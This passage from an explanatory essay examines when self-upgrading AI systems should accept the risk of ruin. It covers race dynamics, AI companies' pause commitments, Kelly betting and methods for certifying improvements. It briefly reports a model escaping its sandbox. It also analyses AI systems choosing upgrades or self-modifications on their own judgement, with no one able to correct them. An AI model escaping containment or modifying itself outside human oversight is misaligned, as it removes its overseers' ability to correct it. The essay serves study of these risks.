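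The table gives the expected utility for one of two identical systems facing this choice when ruin is shared. The two leaps succeed or fail independently, and a system that stays has a 60% chance of success if its rival upgrades successfully.

| | Neither leaps | Only this system leaps | Only the rival leaps | Both leap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two System As | 0.70 | 0.799 | 0.48 | 0.639 |
| Two System Bs | 0.98 | 0.799 | 0.48 | 0.639 |

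The two As are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by leaping no matter what the other does, so both leap and each gets 0.639, less than the 0.70 each would get if both stayed. If a failed leap ruined only the A that made it, both would still leap, but each would get 0.799 and there would be no dilemma.

The two Bs are in a stag hunt, a game named after hunters who can each catch a hare alone but can catch a stag only if they all cooperate. Each B is better off staying if the other stays. Its only reason to leap is the risk that the other will, so it should stay as long as it thinks the chance of that is below 53%.

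The two situations need different remedies. Two Bs need only enough evidence of each other's intentions, which AI systems might be able to provide. Two As would each gain by breaking a promise to stay, so they need someone to enforce the promise or a bargain that changes what each stands to gain. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes such a bargain, in which the leader shares some technical discoveries and the laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology. Both keep to it out of self-interest, but when technological dominance is very valuable, the bargain works only for some sizes of the gap between them.

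*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that the threat of a worse disaster may not make rivals hold back. If the winner gains a large advantage, the prospect of coming second makes waiting less valuable, and the rivals race no matter how large the catastrophe would be.

Whether this is true for B depends on how much its own leap adds to the danger. Suppose shared ruin has a utility of −L. If both systems can leap, two leaps are riskier than one, so B should stay once L is above about 1, even if it knows the rival will leap. But if the first leap ends the race, the risk is 20% whoever takes it. B's expected utility is then 0.799 − 0.2L if it goes first and 0.48 − 0.2L if the rival does. The disaster term is the same in both, so B should go first no matter how large L is.

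This is the argument that "if we don't build it, someone else will". It fails if the rival might hold back, or if B's leap would add to the rival's risk instead of replacing it. It is stronger if B's leap is safer than the rival's, but every developer can believe that about its own leap, and some of them must be wrong.

### Anthropic's conditional commitments

Anthropic used a similar argument when it rewrote its safety policy in February 2026. It had previously committed to keeping the risks from its own models acceptably low whatever other companies did. According to the current version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, a company that paused alone might make the world less safe, because "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace".

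The new commitments apply to "highly capable" models, which include any that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay development and deployment until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it instead has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument, it will match or exceed their precautions, delaying if necessary.

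Anthropic's commitment to delay while ahead suggests that it doesn't think it is in a prisoner's dilemma, where a player should leap even when it knows its rival is not about to. A company that would really give up part of a large lead for safety has preferences more like System B's. The commitment to match careful competitors is also a natural strategy in a stag hunt, but it requires strong evidence about all of them, so it lapses if even one is secretive or careless.

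Neither commitment covers a close race against a careless rival, where the temptation to cut corners is likely to be strongest. Anthropic writes that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, but it does not promise to do so.

GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* gives another reason for the change. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had reached a higher capability threshold could trigger expensive safeguards or even a pause, so Anthropic had an incentive not to declare it. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, acknowledges in *responsible scaling policy v3* that the new version moves away from "binding ourselves to the mast". He adds that the policy had always allowed Anthropic to revise key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones.

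thezvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments, and that some now consider all such promises by AI companies worthless. This distrust does real damage in a stag hunt, where each player holds back only if it believes the others will.

### The pauses of 2026 and the calls to slow down together

*OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused some of its training in August 2026 and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it. In September, chief executive Sam Altman told staff that OpenAI might coordinate a voluntary pause with rival companies, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026). Later that month, OpenAI suspended training of its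 most capable models.

InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that on 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said the company had chosen that suspension without knowing whether other companies applied comparable standards, and that it had hurt OpenAI competitively. But the suspension followed several security incidents, and a company whose own models have just misbehaved has reason to pause even if it cares only about itself. Rivals therefore can't conclude from the suspension that OpenAI would also hold back when its own tests look good.

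Anthropic's most recent delay is somewhat better evidence of restraint. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company paused the general release of new advanced models and moved early training of its next model from November to January, which gives it six more weeks for safety work. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said no safety or security problem had prompted the delay. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a newly trained AI to research future models. Of these measures, the wait is closest to a rule for self-upgrades, since it gives people time to find problems in a model before it helps build its successor.

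In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He instead proposes laws that would slow development, with required testing, outside evaluators working inside companies, and speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. He also hopes for a "Race to the Top", in which companies copy each other's good safety practices to attract staff and customers. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi objects that Anthropic's attempt to lead this race also pushes others to race towards superintelligence.

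Altman and Brockman propose shared standards that would require a company to show that its safeguards are adequate before its models cross each capability threshold. They argue that this would let careful companies keep developing better models without falling behind. Webtekno's *OpenAI, "Yapay Zekâyı Yavaşlatma" Çağrısında Anthropic'e Destek Verdi* notes that, unlike Amodei, they suggest no way to enforce the standards. Standards without enforcement might be enough if the companies are in a stag hunt, but not if they are in a prisoner's dilemma.

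Even in a stag hunt, the companies would need a way to check on one another. OpenAI wants to base the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and it has published its own models' scores. Outsiders can't verify these scores, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that they are hard to compare between companies and don't capture the gains from step-by-step reasoning.

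Perplexity measures capability. In Armstrong and his co-authors' model, rivals usually take bigger risks when they know more about each other's capabilities. A company deciding whether to hold back needs to know what precautions its rivals are taking. Evaluators with the same access as employees, whom Anthropic already uses, are more likely to be able to tell the company about them.

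## How risk adds up over a series of upgrades

A system that upgrades itself once can usually do so again, but only if it survives. If every upgrade carries the same ruin risk q, and the risks are independent, the chance of surviving n upgrades is

(1 − q)^n

If each upgrade carries a 1% risk of ruin, the system has a 90% chance of surviving 10 upgrades and a 37% chance of surviving 100. It is more likely than not to be ruined by the 69th. To keep the total risk over 100 upgrades down to 1%, it would have to keep the risk of each upgrade to about 0.01%.

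If every upgrade carries the same risk, however small, the total risk approaches 100% as the series continues. The total can stay low if the risk of each upgrade shrinks fast enough. For example, if the first upgrade has a 1% risk and each later one has half the risk of the one before, the total stays below 2% however long the series is.

The total risk also depends on whether the risks of the individual upgrades are independent. Suppose every upgrade in the series carries the same risk, which is equally likely to be 0 or 2%. The average is still 1%, but the chance of surviving 100 upgrades is 57% instead of 37%, because in half the cases there is no danger. If the system survives all 100, the probability that its upgrades are the dangerous type falls from 50% to 12%. That is reassuring about the next upgrade only if it resembles the earlier ones.

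### When the average outcome is not the typical one

Suppose each upgrade has a 1% chance of ruining the system, which leaves it worth nothing, and otherwise makes it 5% more valuable. One upgrade then multiplies its expected value by 0.99 × 1.05, or 1.0395, and 100 upgrades multiply it by about 48. But about 63% of systems that attempt 100 upgrades end up worth nothing. The average is high because the other 37% end up about 131 times as valuable.

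An agent with linear utility would never stop upgrading. However many upgrades it has planned, adding one more raises its expected utility by about 4%. Yet if it keeps upgrading forever, it is certain to be ruined. A deadline would end the series, but the agent would still take every upgrade it could before then.

Bounded utility gives the agent a reason to stop. The bounded agent from the earlier comparison of utility functions starts with 1,000 units of output and has a utility of 1 − e^(−x/1000). It should accept 20 of these upgrades, which raise its output to about 2,650 units, and refuse the 21st. It still has an 18% chance of being ruined over those 20 upgrades.

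### When to stop upgrading

The stopping point is easier to see for a system that either achieves its goal or fails. Suppose it starts with a 50% chance of failure, and each upgrade halves that chance but carries a 1% risk of ruin. After k upgrades, its overall chance of success is

0.99^k × (1 − 0.5^(k+1))

The last column of the table gives the break-even ruin risk for the next upgrade.

| Upgrades taken | Chance of surviving them | Chance of success if it survives | Overall chance of success | Break-even risk for the next one |
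|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 50% | 50.0% | 33.3% |
| 1 | 99.0% | 75% | 74.3% | 14.3% |
| 2 | 98.0% | 87.5% | 85.8% | 6.7% |
| 3 | 97.0% | 93.8% | 91.0% | 3.2% |
| 4 | 96.1% | 96.9% | 93.1% | 1.6% |
| 5 | 95.1% | 98.4% | 93.6% | 0.8% |
| 6 | 94.1% | 99.2% | 93.4% | 0.4% |

The system should take five upgrades and refuse the sixth. The sixth is as dangerous as the first, but the first lowers the chance of failure by 25 percentage points and the sixth lowers it by less than one. A system that took all 100 upgrades would almost never fail at its goal if it survived, but it would have a 63% chance of not surviving.

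The system should take two upgrades if the ruin risk is 10%, five if it is 1%, and eight if it is 0.1%, so each tenfold reduction in risk adds only three upgrades.

Each upgrade here is worth less than the last, so it is enough to compare each one with stopping. That shortcut fails if a useless upgrade makes a valuable one possible. Suppose a system has a 70% chance of success, and an upgrade that only adds risk by itself would allow a second that raises the chance to 95%. Even if each upgrade carries a 1% risk, the system should accept the first, because the two together give it a 93% chance of success.

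### Gambler's ruin

In these examples, one failure is fatal and past successes offer no protection. Many real failures only use up part of a reserve, such as a budget or a stock of spare parts. The gambler's ruin problem, which Blaise Pascal posed in 1656, describes this situation.

Suppose a gambler bets one chip at a time and wins 60% of the time. Let r be the chance that the gambler ever falls one chip below the present total. That happens if the next bet loses, or if it wins and the gambler later falls by two chips:

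r = 0.4 + 0.6 × r²

The solution is r = 2/3. (The other solution, r = 1, applies when the gambler wins half the time or less.) To go broke from ten chips, the gambler must fall by one chip ten times, so the chance is (2/3)^10, or 1.7%. From one chip, the chance is 67%.

The damage from a failed upgrade can matter more than how often upgrades fail. A system that starts with a ten-unit reserve, losing one unit with each failure and gaining one with each success, could have a 98% chance of surviving an endless series of upgrades even if 40% of them fail. But if every failure is fatal, a system that keeps upgrading will eventually be destroyed, even at a 1% failure rate.

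### Kelly betting

The gambler with ten chips always stakes one, which is a very timid bet once he has a thousand. Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, worked out what fraction of a growing fortune to stake. His gambler receives baseball results over a private wire before bookmakers hear them, but some of the results arrive wrong.

Staking everything on each game gives the highest expected fortune, but the gambler is certain to go broke eventually. Suppose instead that the gambler stakes a fraction f each time at even money. Each win multiplies the fortune by 1 + f and each loss multiplies it by 1 − f. If the chance of winning is p, the long-run growth rate per bet is

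g = p × ln(1 + f) + (1 − p) × ln(1 − f)

This is highest where its slope is zero:

p / (1 + f) = (1 − p) / (1 − f), so f = 2p − 1

A gambler who wins 60% of the time should therefore stake 20%. The table compares the result of a typical run of 100 bets (60 wins and 40 losses) with the average result over all possible runs.

| Fraction staked | Fortune after a typical run | Average fortune |
|---|---|---|
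| 10% | 4.5 times the start | 7.2 times |
| 20% | 7.5 times | 50.5 times |
| 40% | 0.78 times | 2,200 times |
| 50% | 0.03 times | 13,800 times |
| 100% | 0 | 83 million times |

Staking half of one's money on each bet earns 10% per bet on average, but the typical gambler who does it loses 97% of the money. This happens because recovering from a 50% loss takes a 100% gain, and a win at this stake adds only 50%.

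If the true chance of winning is 55%, the right stake is 10%, and a gambler who overestimates the odds and stakes 20% has a long-run growth rate of about zero. Staking half the Kelly amount gives up only a quarter of the growth when the estimate is right, which is one reason many gamblers do it. A developer who is unsure of an upgrade's failure rate has the same reason to hold back.

Kelly stated that his rule applies only when the gambler can reinvest winnings and vary the size of the bet. A gambler who can bet only one dollar a week, with no reinvesting, should maximise the expected value of each bet instead.

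### Spreading an upgrade over several copies

Software can meet both conditions if it runs as many separate copies. Suppose an upgrade triples the value of every copy that receives it, but has a 20% chance of containing a flaw that destroys them all. Copies that do not receive it are unaffected. If a winning bet earns b times its stake, the Kelly fraction is p − (1 − p)/b. Here b is 2, because tripling adds twice the original value, so the upgrade should go to

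0.8 − 0.2/2 = 70% of the copies

A successful upgrade multiplies total value by 2.4, and a failed one leaves 30% of it. Ten such upgrades, with eight successes and two failures, multiply the total by about 99. A developer who upgraded every copy each time would have an 89% chance of losing them all over the ten upgrades.

The split is right only if the upgraded copies succeed or fail together. If each copy had an independent 20% chance of failure, a developer with thousands of copies could upgrade all of them and reliably keep about 80%, each worth three times as much. Copies that share code are more likely to share a flaw, so independent failures are probably less common.

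If the developer can try the upgrade on one copy first, as in the earlier example with copies of System B, it should do that instead of splitting. Splitting is for flaws that show up only after the chance to upgrade the remaining copies has passed.

A single system with no copies stakes everything on every upgrade, so by Kelly's standard it should refuse any risk of total ruin, just as an agent with logarithmic utility would. But the answer can change if some value survives a failure. The series of upgrades with 5% gains and a 1% risk of failure has a positive long-run growth rate as long as a failure leaves at least 0.8% of the value intact. An old copy in storage that could slowly rebuild the rest might be enough.

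### Samuelson's objection

For decades, the economist Paul Samuelson opposed treating Kelly's rule as the rational way to bet. A Kelly bettor will almost certainly end up ahead of anyone who keeps staking a different fraction, if both play for long enough. But Samuelson (1971) argued in *The “Fallacy” of Maximizing the Geometric Mean in Long Sequences* that the rule is optimal only for logarithmic utility, however long the series of bets.

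In the 60% bet, for example, an agent whose utility is the square root of its wealth should stake 38%, while one whose utility is −1/wealth, which is more cautious than the logarithm, should stake 10%. These fractions are the same whether the agent expects one bet or a million. Over many bets, the square-root agent will probably finish far behind a Kelly bettor, but it accepts this for a small chance of an enormous fortune. In his 1979 paper *Why We Should Not Make Mean Log of Wealth Big*, Samuelson conceded that the Kelly bettor would very probably beat him, but he did not think this was a reason to give up his own tastes for risk.

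*A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections* (Ziemba, 2016) defends Kelly betting but accepts that Samuelson was right about the theory. Ziemba describes 1,000 simulated runs of 700 bets, each with an expected profit of 14% of the stake. Starting from $1,000, the median Kelly bettor finished with about $17,000, and a sixth of bettors made more than 100 times their money. The unluckiest bettor finished with $18. Betting half as much cut the median to about $8,000 but also cut the chance of losing more than half the money from 8% to 1%.

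He adds that a Kelly bettor can't go bankrupt without borrowing, since the rule never stakes everything unless a win is certain. If money comes in whole units, rounding the bet down always leaves at least one unit. By the same reasoning, a developer with ten copies should upgrade seven, and a developer with one copy should not upgrade it.

Samuelson argued in *Risk and Uncertainty* (1963) that an insurer does not reduce its risk by doubling the number of ships it insures, because it adds more risks of the same size. Insurance reduces risk by dividing each risk among more people. Running an upgrade on a few of many copies divides the risk in this way, while a longer series of upgrades to one system only adds to it.

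A long series of upgrades can still be worth accepting. Ross (1999) shows that accepting a long series of good independent bets is consistent with expected utility theory, and quite common. But the agent has to be able to survive losing any one of them.

### The dispute over ergodicity economics

The physicist Ole Peters thinks the problem lies in expected value itself. A process is ergodic if one individual's average over time equals the expected value at a single moment. Compounding wealth is not ergodic. If a coin toss raises wealth by 50% on heads and cuts it by 40% on tails, expected wealth grows by 5% a round. But a head and a tail together multiply wealth by 0.9, so a typical gambler loses about 5% a round. *The time interpretation of expected utility theory* (2018) argues that in such cases the expected value has no connection to what any individual experiences over time.

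Ergodicity economics, the programme built on this idea, assumes that people maximise the long-run growth rate of their wealth. This leads to the same choices as logarithmic utility when gains compound, and the same choices as linear utility when gains add up. According to *The time resolution of the St Petersburg paradox*, Daniel Bernoulli arrived at growth maximisation by accident in the eighteenth century, when he proposed logarithmic utility to describe how people value money.

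Peters made the case to a wide audience in 2019 with *The ergodicity problem in economics*. Doctor, Wakker and Wang criticised it in the same journal in *Economists’ views on the ergodicity problem* (2020), and Peters published a reply. *‘Ergodicity Economics’ is Pseudoscience* (2023) goes further, arguing that Peters never defines the economic problem he is trying to solve and that his theory makes few testable predictions.

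The last complaint seems too strong. *Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans* tested a prediction by having people gamble under two sets of rules. The same people's choices fitted roughly logarithmic utility when gains and losses compounded and roughly linear utility when they were added, a change that a fixed utility function would not predict.

But how people behave does not settle how an agent should choose. Expected utility theory does not assume that wealth is ergodic. It can handle a one-off decision, or a whole series treated as a single decision. An agent with linear utility that takes 100 risky upgrades may already know that it will probably be ruined. Pointing out that the typical outcome is bad gives it no new information, so Samuelson's objection applies to Peters as much as to Kelly.

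Aiming to do well in the long run is also compatible with more than one rule. *A new long-term measure of sustainable growth under uncertainty* proposes dividing the average growth rate by its variability, and by that measure the best stake on the 60% bet is zero.

The dispute is more useful to people who train AI systems than to the systems themselves. Reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it, normally maximises expected total reward. *Beyond expected value* (2025) points out that this total can grow exponentially in expectation while the long-run result of a single run almost surely decays to zero. It proposes maximising a mixture:

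(1 − λ) × expected total reward + λ × long-run growth rate

Here λ (lambda) is a number between 0 and 1 that the developer chooses. *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (2026) explains that the method estimates growth from recent rewards along a single run, using a version of the geometric mean. This should discourage bets like staking half. It would probably do little about rare ruin, because a run contains only the gains until ruin happens.

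### When the system's reasoning is imperfect

Even if every upgrade works as intended, a system could damage itself over a series of them if it is slightly careless in choosing them. Everitt and colleagues showed that a perfectly rational agent would not change itself for the worse. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) studies what happens when the agent is not perfectly rational.

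The model is otherwise the same, with future utility discounted by a factor γ at each step. But the agent is now an "ε-optimizer", meaning that its choice can fall short of the best available expected total by up to ε. After t steps, the expected loss in what it can still achieve, compared with keeping its original policy, can be as large as

min( ε / γ^(t−1), 1 / (1 − γ) )

The second term is the largest total possible, so a loss that large is a loss of everything. In the proof, a loss of size δ at step t counts as only γ^(t−1) × δ at the start. The agent may overlook anything that counts for less than ε, which can include a catastrophe far in the future.

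Suppose γ is 0.9, so the largest possible total is 10, and ε is 0.01, a thousandth of that. The possible loss is 0.01 at the first step, about 1.7 by step 50, and the full 10 by step 67. Tětek and colleagues construct an agent that comes close to this limit. With these numbers, it acts perfectly for 66 steps, replacing its policy each time, and then acts as badly as possible forever. Measured from the first step, this lowers the total by less than 0.01. An ε-optimizer that could not modify itself would never be more than 0.01 short of the best total.

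A more patient agent deteriorates more slowly. If γ is 0.99 and ε is still a thousandth of the largest total, losing everything takes 689 steps instead of 67. If the agent's designers really care so little about the future, the loss is tiny by their own standard. It is a problem if they want good long-run results and use heavy discounting only to make the agent's calculations manageable.

Losses from other imperfections do not grow in this way. Tětek and colleagues also consider agents that optimise perfectly but have a slightly wrong utility function, wrong beliefs about the world or too much impatience. With γ at 0.9, an error of 0.01 in the utility function can cause a loss of up to 0.2 out of 10, and an error of 0.01 in the agent's beliefs a loss of up to about 1.7. These losses can be larger than the careless agent's at first, but they are no worse at step 1,000 than at step 1. A perfect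 optimiser never chooses a successor that is worse by its own standards, so it passes on its mistakes without adding to them.

These are all worst cases, and the paper does not claim that a typical agent would do so badly. It assumes that the agent can make any change to itself at any time and that nobody can correct it. It also puts a strict cap on each error, whereas a real system might make mostly tiny errors and an occasional huge one. As in Everitt and colleagues' model, the agent always gets exactly the policy it picks, so the 1% chance that an upgrade breaks would be an additional risk.

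Tětek and colleagues ask whether an agent that knew it was careless would be more reluctant to modify itself. In their model, this knowledge might not help, because the agent would be just as careless when reasoning about its carelessness and could check a successor only with its own judgement.

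## How to certify that a change is an improvement

A careless agent needs a better way to check a successor than its own judgement. It can use an acceptance rule, a test that the successor must pass before it replaces the current agent. The strictest rules require a mathematical proof that the change is an improvement, while weaker ones require only statistical evidence.

### The Gödel machine

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the best-known rule of the strict kind in *Gödel Machines* (2003). His machine runs two programs side by side. One works on the task, and the other searches for proofs about possible rewrites of the machine's code, including rewrites of the proof searcher itself. The proofs start from axioms that describe the hardware, the initial code, the environment and the utility function. The machine carries out a rewrite once it has proved a statement of this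 form:

expected utility of rewriting now > expected utility of leaving the code as it is

Leaving the code as it is means continuing to search, so the right-hand side includes the option value of any better rewrite the machine might find later. A helpful rewrite therefore does not qualify if waiting for another would help more. Schmidhuber shows that any rewrite the machine makes is the best choice open to it, given its own axioms and utility function.

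The machine doesn't have to calculate either side exactly. It may be easy to prove that doubling the speed of a subroutine is worth the time it takes to make the change. Small rewrites are often easier to justify than complete ones. Schmidhuber imagines an agent that has an empty fridge at 8 p.m. and knows the shops close at 8.30. It can prove that it should set off now and plan the details of the route later.

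Some good rewrites will never pass. By Gödel's incompleteness theorem, any consistent formal system that includes ordinary arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, and the statement that a rewrite is useful could be one of them. Replacing the proof searcher is especially difficult. Ideally, the machine would prove that everything the new searcher proves is true, but by Löb's theorem, a consistent system can't prove this in general even about its own proofs.

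For a system that learns, the practical obstacles are worse. To prove that retraining a language model on new data will help, the machine would need a mathematical description of what users will ask for next year and of how billions of weights will respond to the training. The difficulty is getting an accurate model of such a complicated system and then proving anything about it. Randomness is not the obstacle, as *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) points out, because axioms can include probabilities. If one of the axioms is false, the machine can still approve a ruinous rewrite on the basis of a valid proof.

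### Judging a new policy from old data

Researchers in reinforcement learning have developed guarantees that rely on data instead of proofs about the whole system. A policy gives the probability of each action in each situation. A trajectory is one run of the system, and its return is the total reward, usually with later rewards discounted. A policy's performance is its expected return. Safe policy improvement means finding a new policy that, with high probability, performs at least as well as the old one.

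Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, do this without running the new policy at all. The user chooses a minimum performance, such as an estimate of the old policy's, and an error rate, such as 5%. The method has five steps:

1. Collect trajectories from the old policy, recording how likely it was to take each action.
2. Use a fifth of them to search for one promising candidate.
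3. Use the other four-fifths to estimate how well that candidate would perform.
4. Calculate a lower confidence bound, a figure that exceeds the candidate's true performance in at most 5% of cases.
5. Adopt the candidate if the bound is at least the minimum. Otherwise, report "No Solution Found" and keep the old policy.

The third step works by reweighting. Suppose the old policy showed visitors to a website advert X half the time and advert Y half the time, and the candidate would show X 80% of the time. Each visitor who saw X now counts 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 times, and each who saw Y counts 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 times. If 30% of visitors bought something after X and 10% after Y, the estimate for the candidate is

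0.5 × 1.6 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.26

which is what the candidate would really achieve. In longer trajectories the weights multiply. A visitor who saw X ten times in a row counts 110 times, so a few unusual visitors can dominate the estimate, and the method may need enormous amounts of data to judge long sequences of decisions.

The data used to search for a candidate must be separate from the data used to test it. If the method tested two bad candidates on the same data, each could have a 5% chance of passing, so the chance of approving at least one could be as high as 10%. A search through thousands of candidates would almost certainly find one that passed by luck.

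Thomas and colleagues tried the method on Mountain Car, a standard problem in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb a hill. With their strictest bound, the method never approved a change from 50 trajectories. It approved improvements with 900, or with 400 if the search stayed closer to the old policy. A looser bound, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the data, needed as few as 50, but its 5% limit on errors is only approximate. In practice, every version wrongly approved a policy less than 0.6% of the time. This is well below the 5% limit, but the same caution makes the method sometimes reject good candidates.

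The 5% applies to one change. The paper originally claimed that the error rate over any number of rounds was at most 10%, but *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017) corrected this limit to 5% times the number of rounds.

### Keeping the old behaviour where data are thin

Thomas and colleagues accept or reject a candidate as a whole. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2017) introduces SPIBB, an algorithm that instead decides separately for each action in each situation. It counts how often each action appears in the data for that situation. If the count is below a threshold, the new policy keeps the old policy's probability for that action. Otherwise, the new policy can optimise that probability. Suppose a delivery robot has gone straight on or left at a junction hundreds of times, but has turned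 right only twice. It will keep turning right as often as before, and will choose between the other two actions by their estimated value.

In one experiment, an agent crossed a five-by-five grid in which a quarter of its moves went in the wrong direction. The old policy scored 0.4 and the best possible policy 0.6. Laroche and colleagues generated random data and trained new policies on them 100,000 times. Ordinary reinforcement learning improved on the old policy on average, but in the worst 1% of runs it did far worse, sometimes even with a lot of data. The old policy took some actions so rarely that one might appear in the data only once or twice, turn out well by chance, and be favoured by the new policy. SPIBB's worst 1% of runs scored close to the old policy or above it, though they sometimes scored lower when there was very little data and the threshold was low.

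The theorem in the paper can't explain this safety, so the evidence for SPIBB is mainly experimental. For ordinary learning on this grid, the sufficient condition that Laroche and colleagues start from requires about 8 million observations of every action in every square to be 95% sure of losing no more than 0.1. They set SPIBB's threshold at around 20 observations or fewer. At that level, the limit their theorem puts on SPIBB's loss is many times larger than the highest possible score, so it rules out nothing. A variant with no guarantee of improvement, which may use a rarely seen action less often than the existing policy does but never more often, was even safer in most of the tests.

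Caution helps more when the starting policy is good. On randomly generated problems with a poor starting policy, ordinary learning was better on average and safer, because almost any change was an improvement. With a very good starting policy, only the SPIBB algorithms stayed safe. Systems A and B differ in the same way, so A can accept a risk that B can't.

SPIBB also worked with a neural network. In 300 runs of a simulated helicopter task, the standard algorithm DQN produced policies that were worse on average than the old one. The SPIBB version produced policies that were better on average, and with a threshold of at least eight, it also improved on the old policy in the worst 10% of runs.

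### Mixing in a small share of the new policy

A third approach is to adopt only a little of the candidate at a time. In conservative policy iteration, which Kakade and Langford (2002) introduced in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, the system mixes in a share α (alpha) of the candidate:

new policy = (1 − α) × old policy + α × candidate

If α is 1%, the system follows the candidate in one decision out of a hundred.

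Kakade and Langford warned that a candidate that always picks the action with the highest estimated value can lower performance, because small errors in the estimates can add up over many steps. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, errors of at most 1% of the highest possible value can lower performance by up to 18% of that value. Switching completely to the candidate is sure to help only if it chooses better actions in every situation.

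A partial switch needs less. Let A be the average advantage of the candidate's actions over the old policy's, in the situations the old policy leads to, and let R be the highest possible reward per step. The mixture then improves performance by at least

[α / (1 − γ)] × [A − 2αR / (1 − γ)]

The first part grows with α because the system uses better actions more often. The subtraction accounts for the risk that those actions can also lead to unfamiliar situations, where the candidate may do badly. The guaranteed gain is largest, at A²/8R, when α = (1 − γ)A / 4R.

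With γ at 0.9, R at 1 and A at 0.1, the best share is 0.25%, and the guaranteed gain is 0.00125. Doubling the share would reduce the guaranteed gain to zero, much as betting twice the Kelly fraction leaves a gambler with almost no long-run growth.

Guarantees this cautious are hard to use. Thomas and colleagues tried conservative policy iteration on a four-by-four grid, and it needed more than 1,400 trajectories to make a single change. They add that Kakade and Langford's analysis was meant to explain how the method scales, not to provide a practical safety guarantee. *On the Performance Bounds of some Policy Search Dynamic Programming Algorithms* (2013) restates the limit on how many changes the method makes before it stops, which is 6,480 if γ is 0.9 and the tolerance is a tenth of the highest possible value. The method also assumes that the agent can restart any number of times from a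 chosen range of situations, which a ruined system cannot do.

Recent work has made small steps more practical. *Monotone and Conservative Policy Iteration Beyond the Tabular Case* (2025) extends the theory to problems with too many situations to list in a table. In *Deep SPI*, Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke (2025) prove that, for agents that learn a model of their world as they act, performance keeps improving if each update stays close enough to the current policy. Their algorithm matched or beat PPO, a widely used training method, on 57 Atari games, so the theoretical guarantee didn't reduce performance there.

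### What small gains cost to verify

Wu and colleagues apply the statistical approach to self-upgrades in general. Their Statistical Gödel Machine replaces the proof with a certificate: evidence that the candidate beats the incumbent on a stated measure, with a limited chance of error. The simplest version runs both systems on the same n randomly chosen tasks, scores each system from 0 to 1 on every task, and subtracts the incumbent's score from the candidate's, so each difference is between −1 and 1.

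Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the average of such numbers is likely to stray from its true value. It gives this lower bound on the candidate's true gain:

observed gain − √( 2 × ln(1 / error rate) / n )

The candidate passes if the bound is above zero. At a 5% error rate, this means n must be more than about 6 divided by the square of the observed gain.

| Gain | Pairs to confirm an observed gain of this size | Pairs for a 90% chance of confirming a true gain of this size |
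|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 150 | 530 |
| 0.10 | 600 | 2,100 |
| 0.05 | 2,400 | 8,400 |
| 0.02 | 15,000 | 53,000 |
| 0.01 | 60,000 | 211,000 |

The last column is higher because chance can lower a measured gain as well as raise it. A candidate with a true gain of 0.10 will show a smaller gain about half the time, so with 600 pairs it has only about an even chance of passing.

Halving the gain quadruples the number of pairs needed to verify it. Tightening the error rate has a much smaller effect. Cutting it 50,000-fold, from 5% to one in a million, raises the number of pairs for an observed gain of 0.10 from 600 to about 2,800. So if a developer can't run enough pairs to verify a small improvement, accepting a slightly higher chance of error won't reduce the number enough. The developer would do better to combine several small changes and test them together, although the test would then not show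 which of them helped.

Hoeffding's inequality also requires more tasks than necessary when each task is pass or fail. Wu and colleagues use an exact test that ignores every task on which the two systems get the same result. If the candidate is no better than the incumbent, it should win at most half of the remaining tasks on average. Suppose it wins 12 and loses 4 out of 80 tasks, a gain of 0.10. A fair coin would land heads at least 12 times in 16 flips only 3.8% of the time, so 80 tasks are enough instead of 600. If the systems still disagree on a fifth of the tasks but the gain is only 0.02, the test needs about 1,500 tasks.

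This matters most for System B. Suppose a developer can run it on many tasks like its real one, and the leap has raised its success rate from 98% to 99.9%. With Hoeffding's inequality, confirming that gain takes about 16,600 pairs, while confirming System A's much larger gain takes 67. The exact test typically needs about 250 pairs for B and 17 for A, because two systems that nearly always succeed rarely disagree. Verifying B's improvement still takes about 15 times as many pairs as verifying A's, and B's improvement is worth much less.

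Researchers often work with far less evidence. *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (2026) describes an experiment in which harnesses, the programs that give a language model its tools and instructions, improve themselves. The experiment used 8 software problems for validation and two sets of 20 for the final evaluation. With 8 problems, a candidate passes the exact test at a 5% error rate only if it wins at least five and loses none, or wins seven and loses one.

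Wu and colleagues tested a program that relied on such small samples. It adjusted the settings of a numerical calculation and adopted any change that did better on eight randomly drawn tasks. In 76.5% of 40-round runs, it adopted at least one change that was not an improvement. Some of those changes made no difference, so the figure overstates the harm, but the program could not identify which ones.

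### What a certificate does not cover

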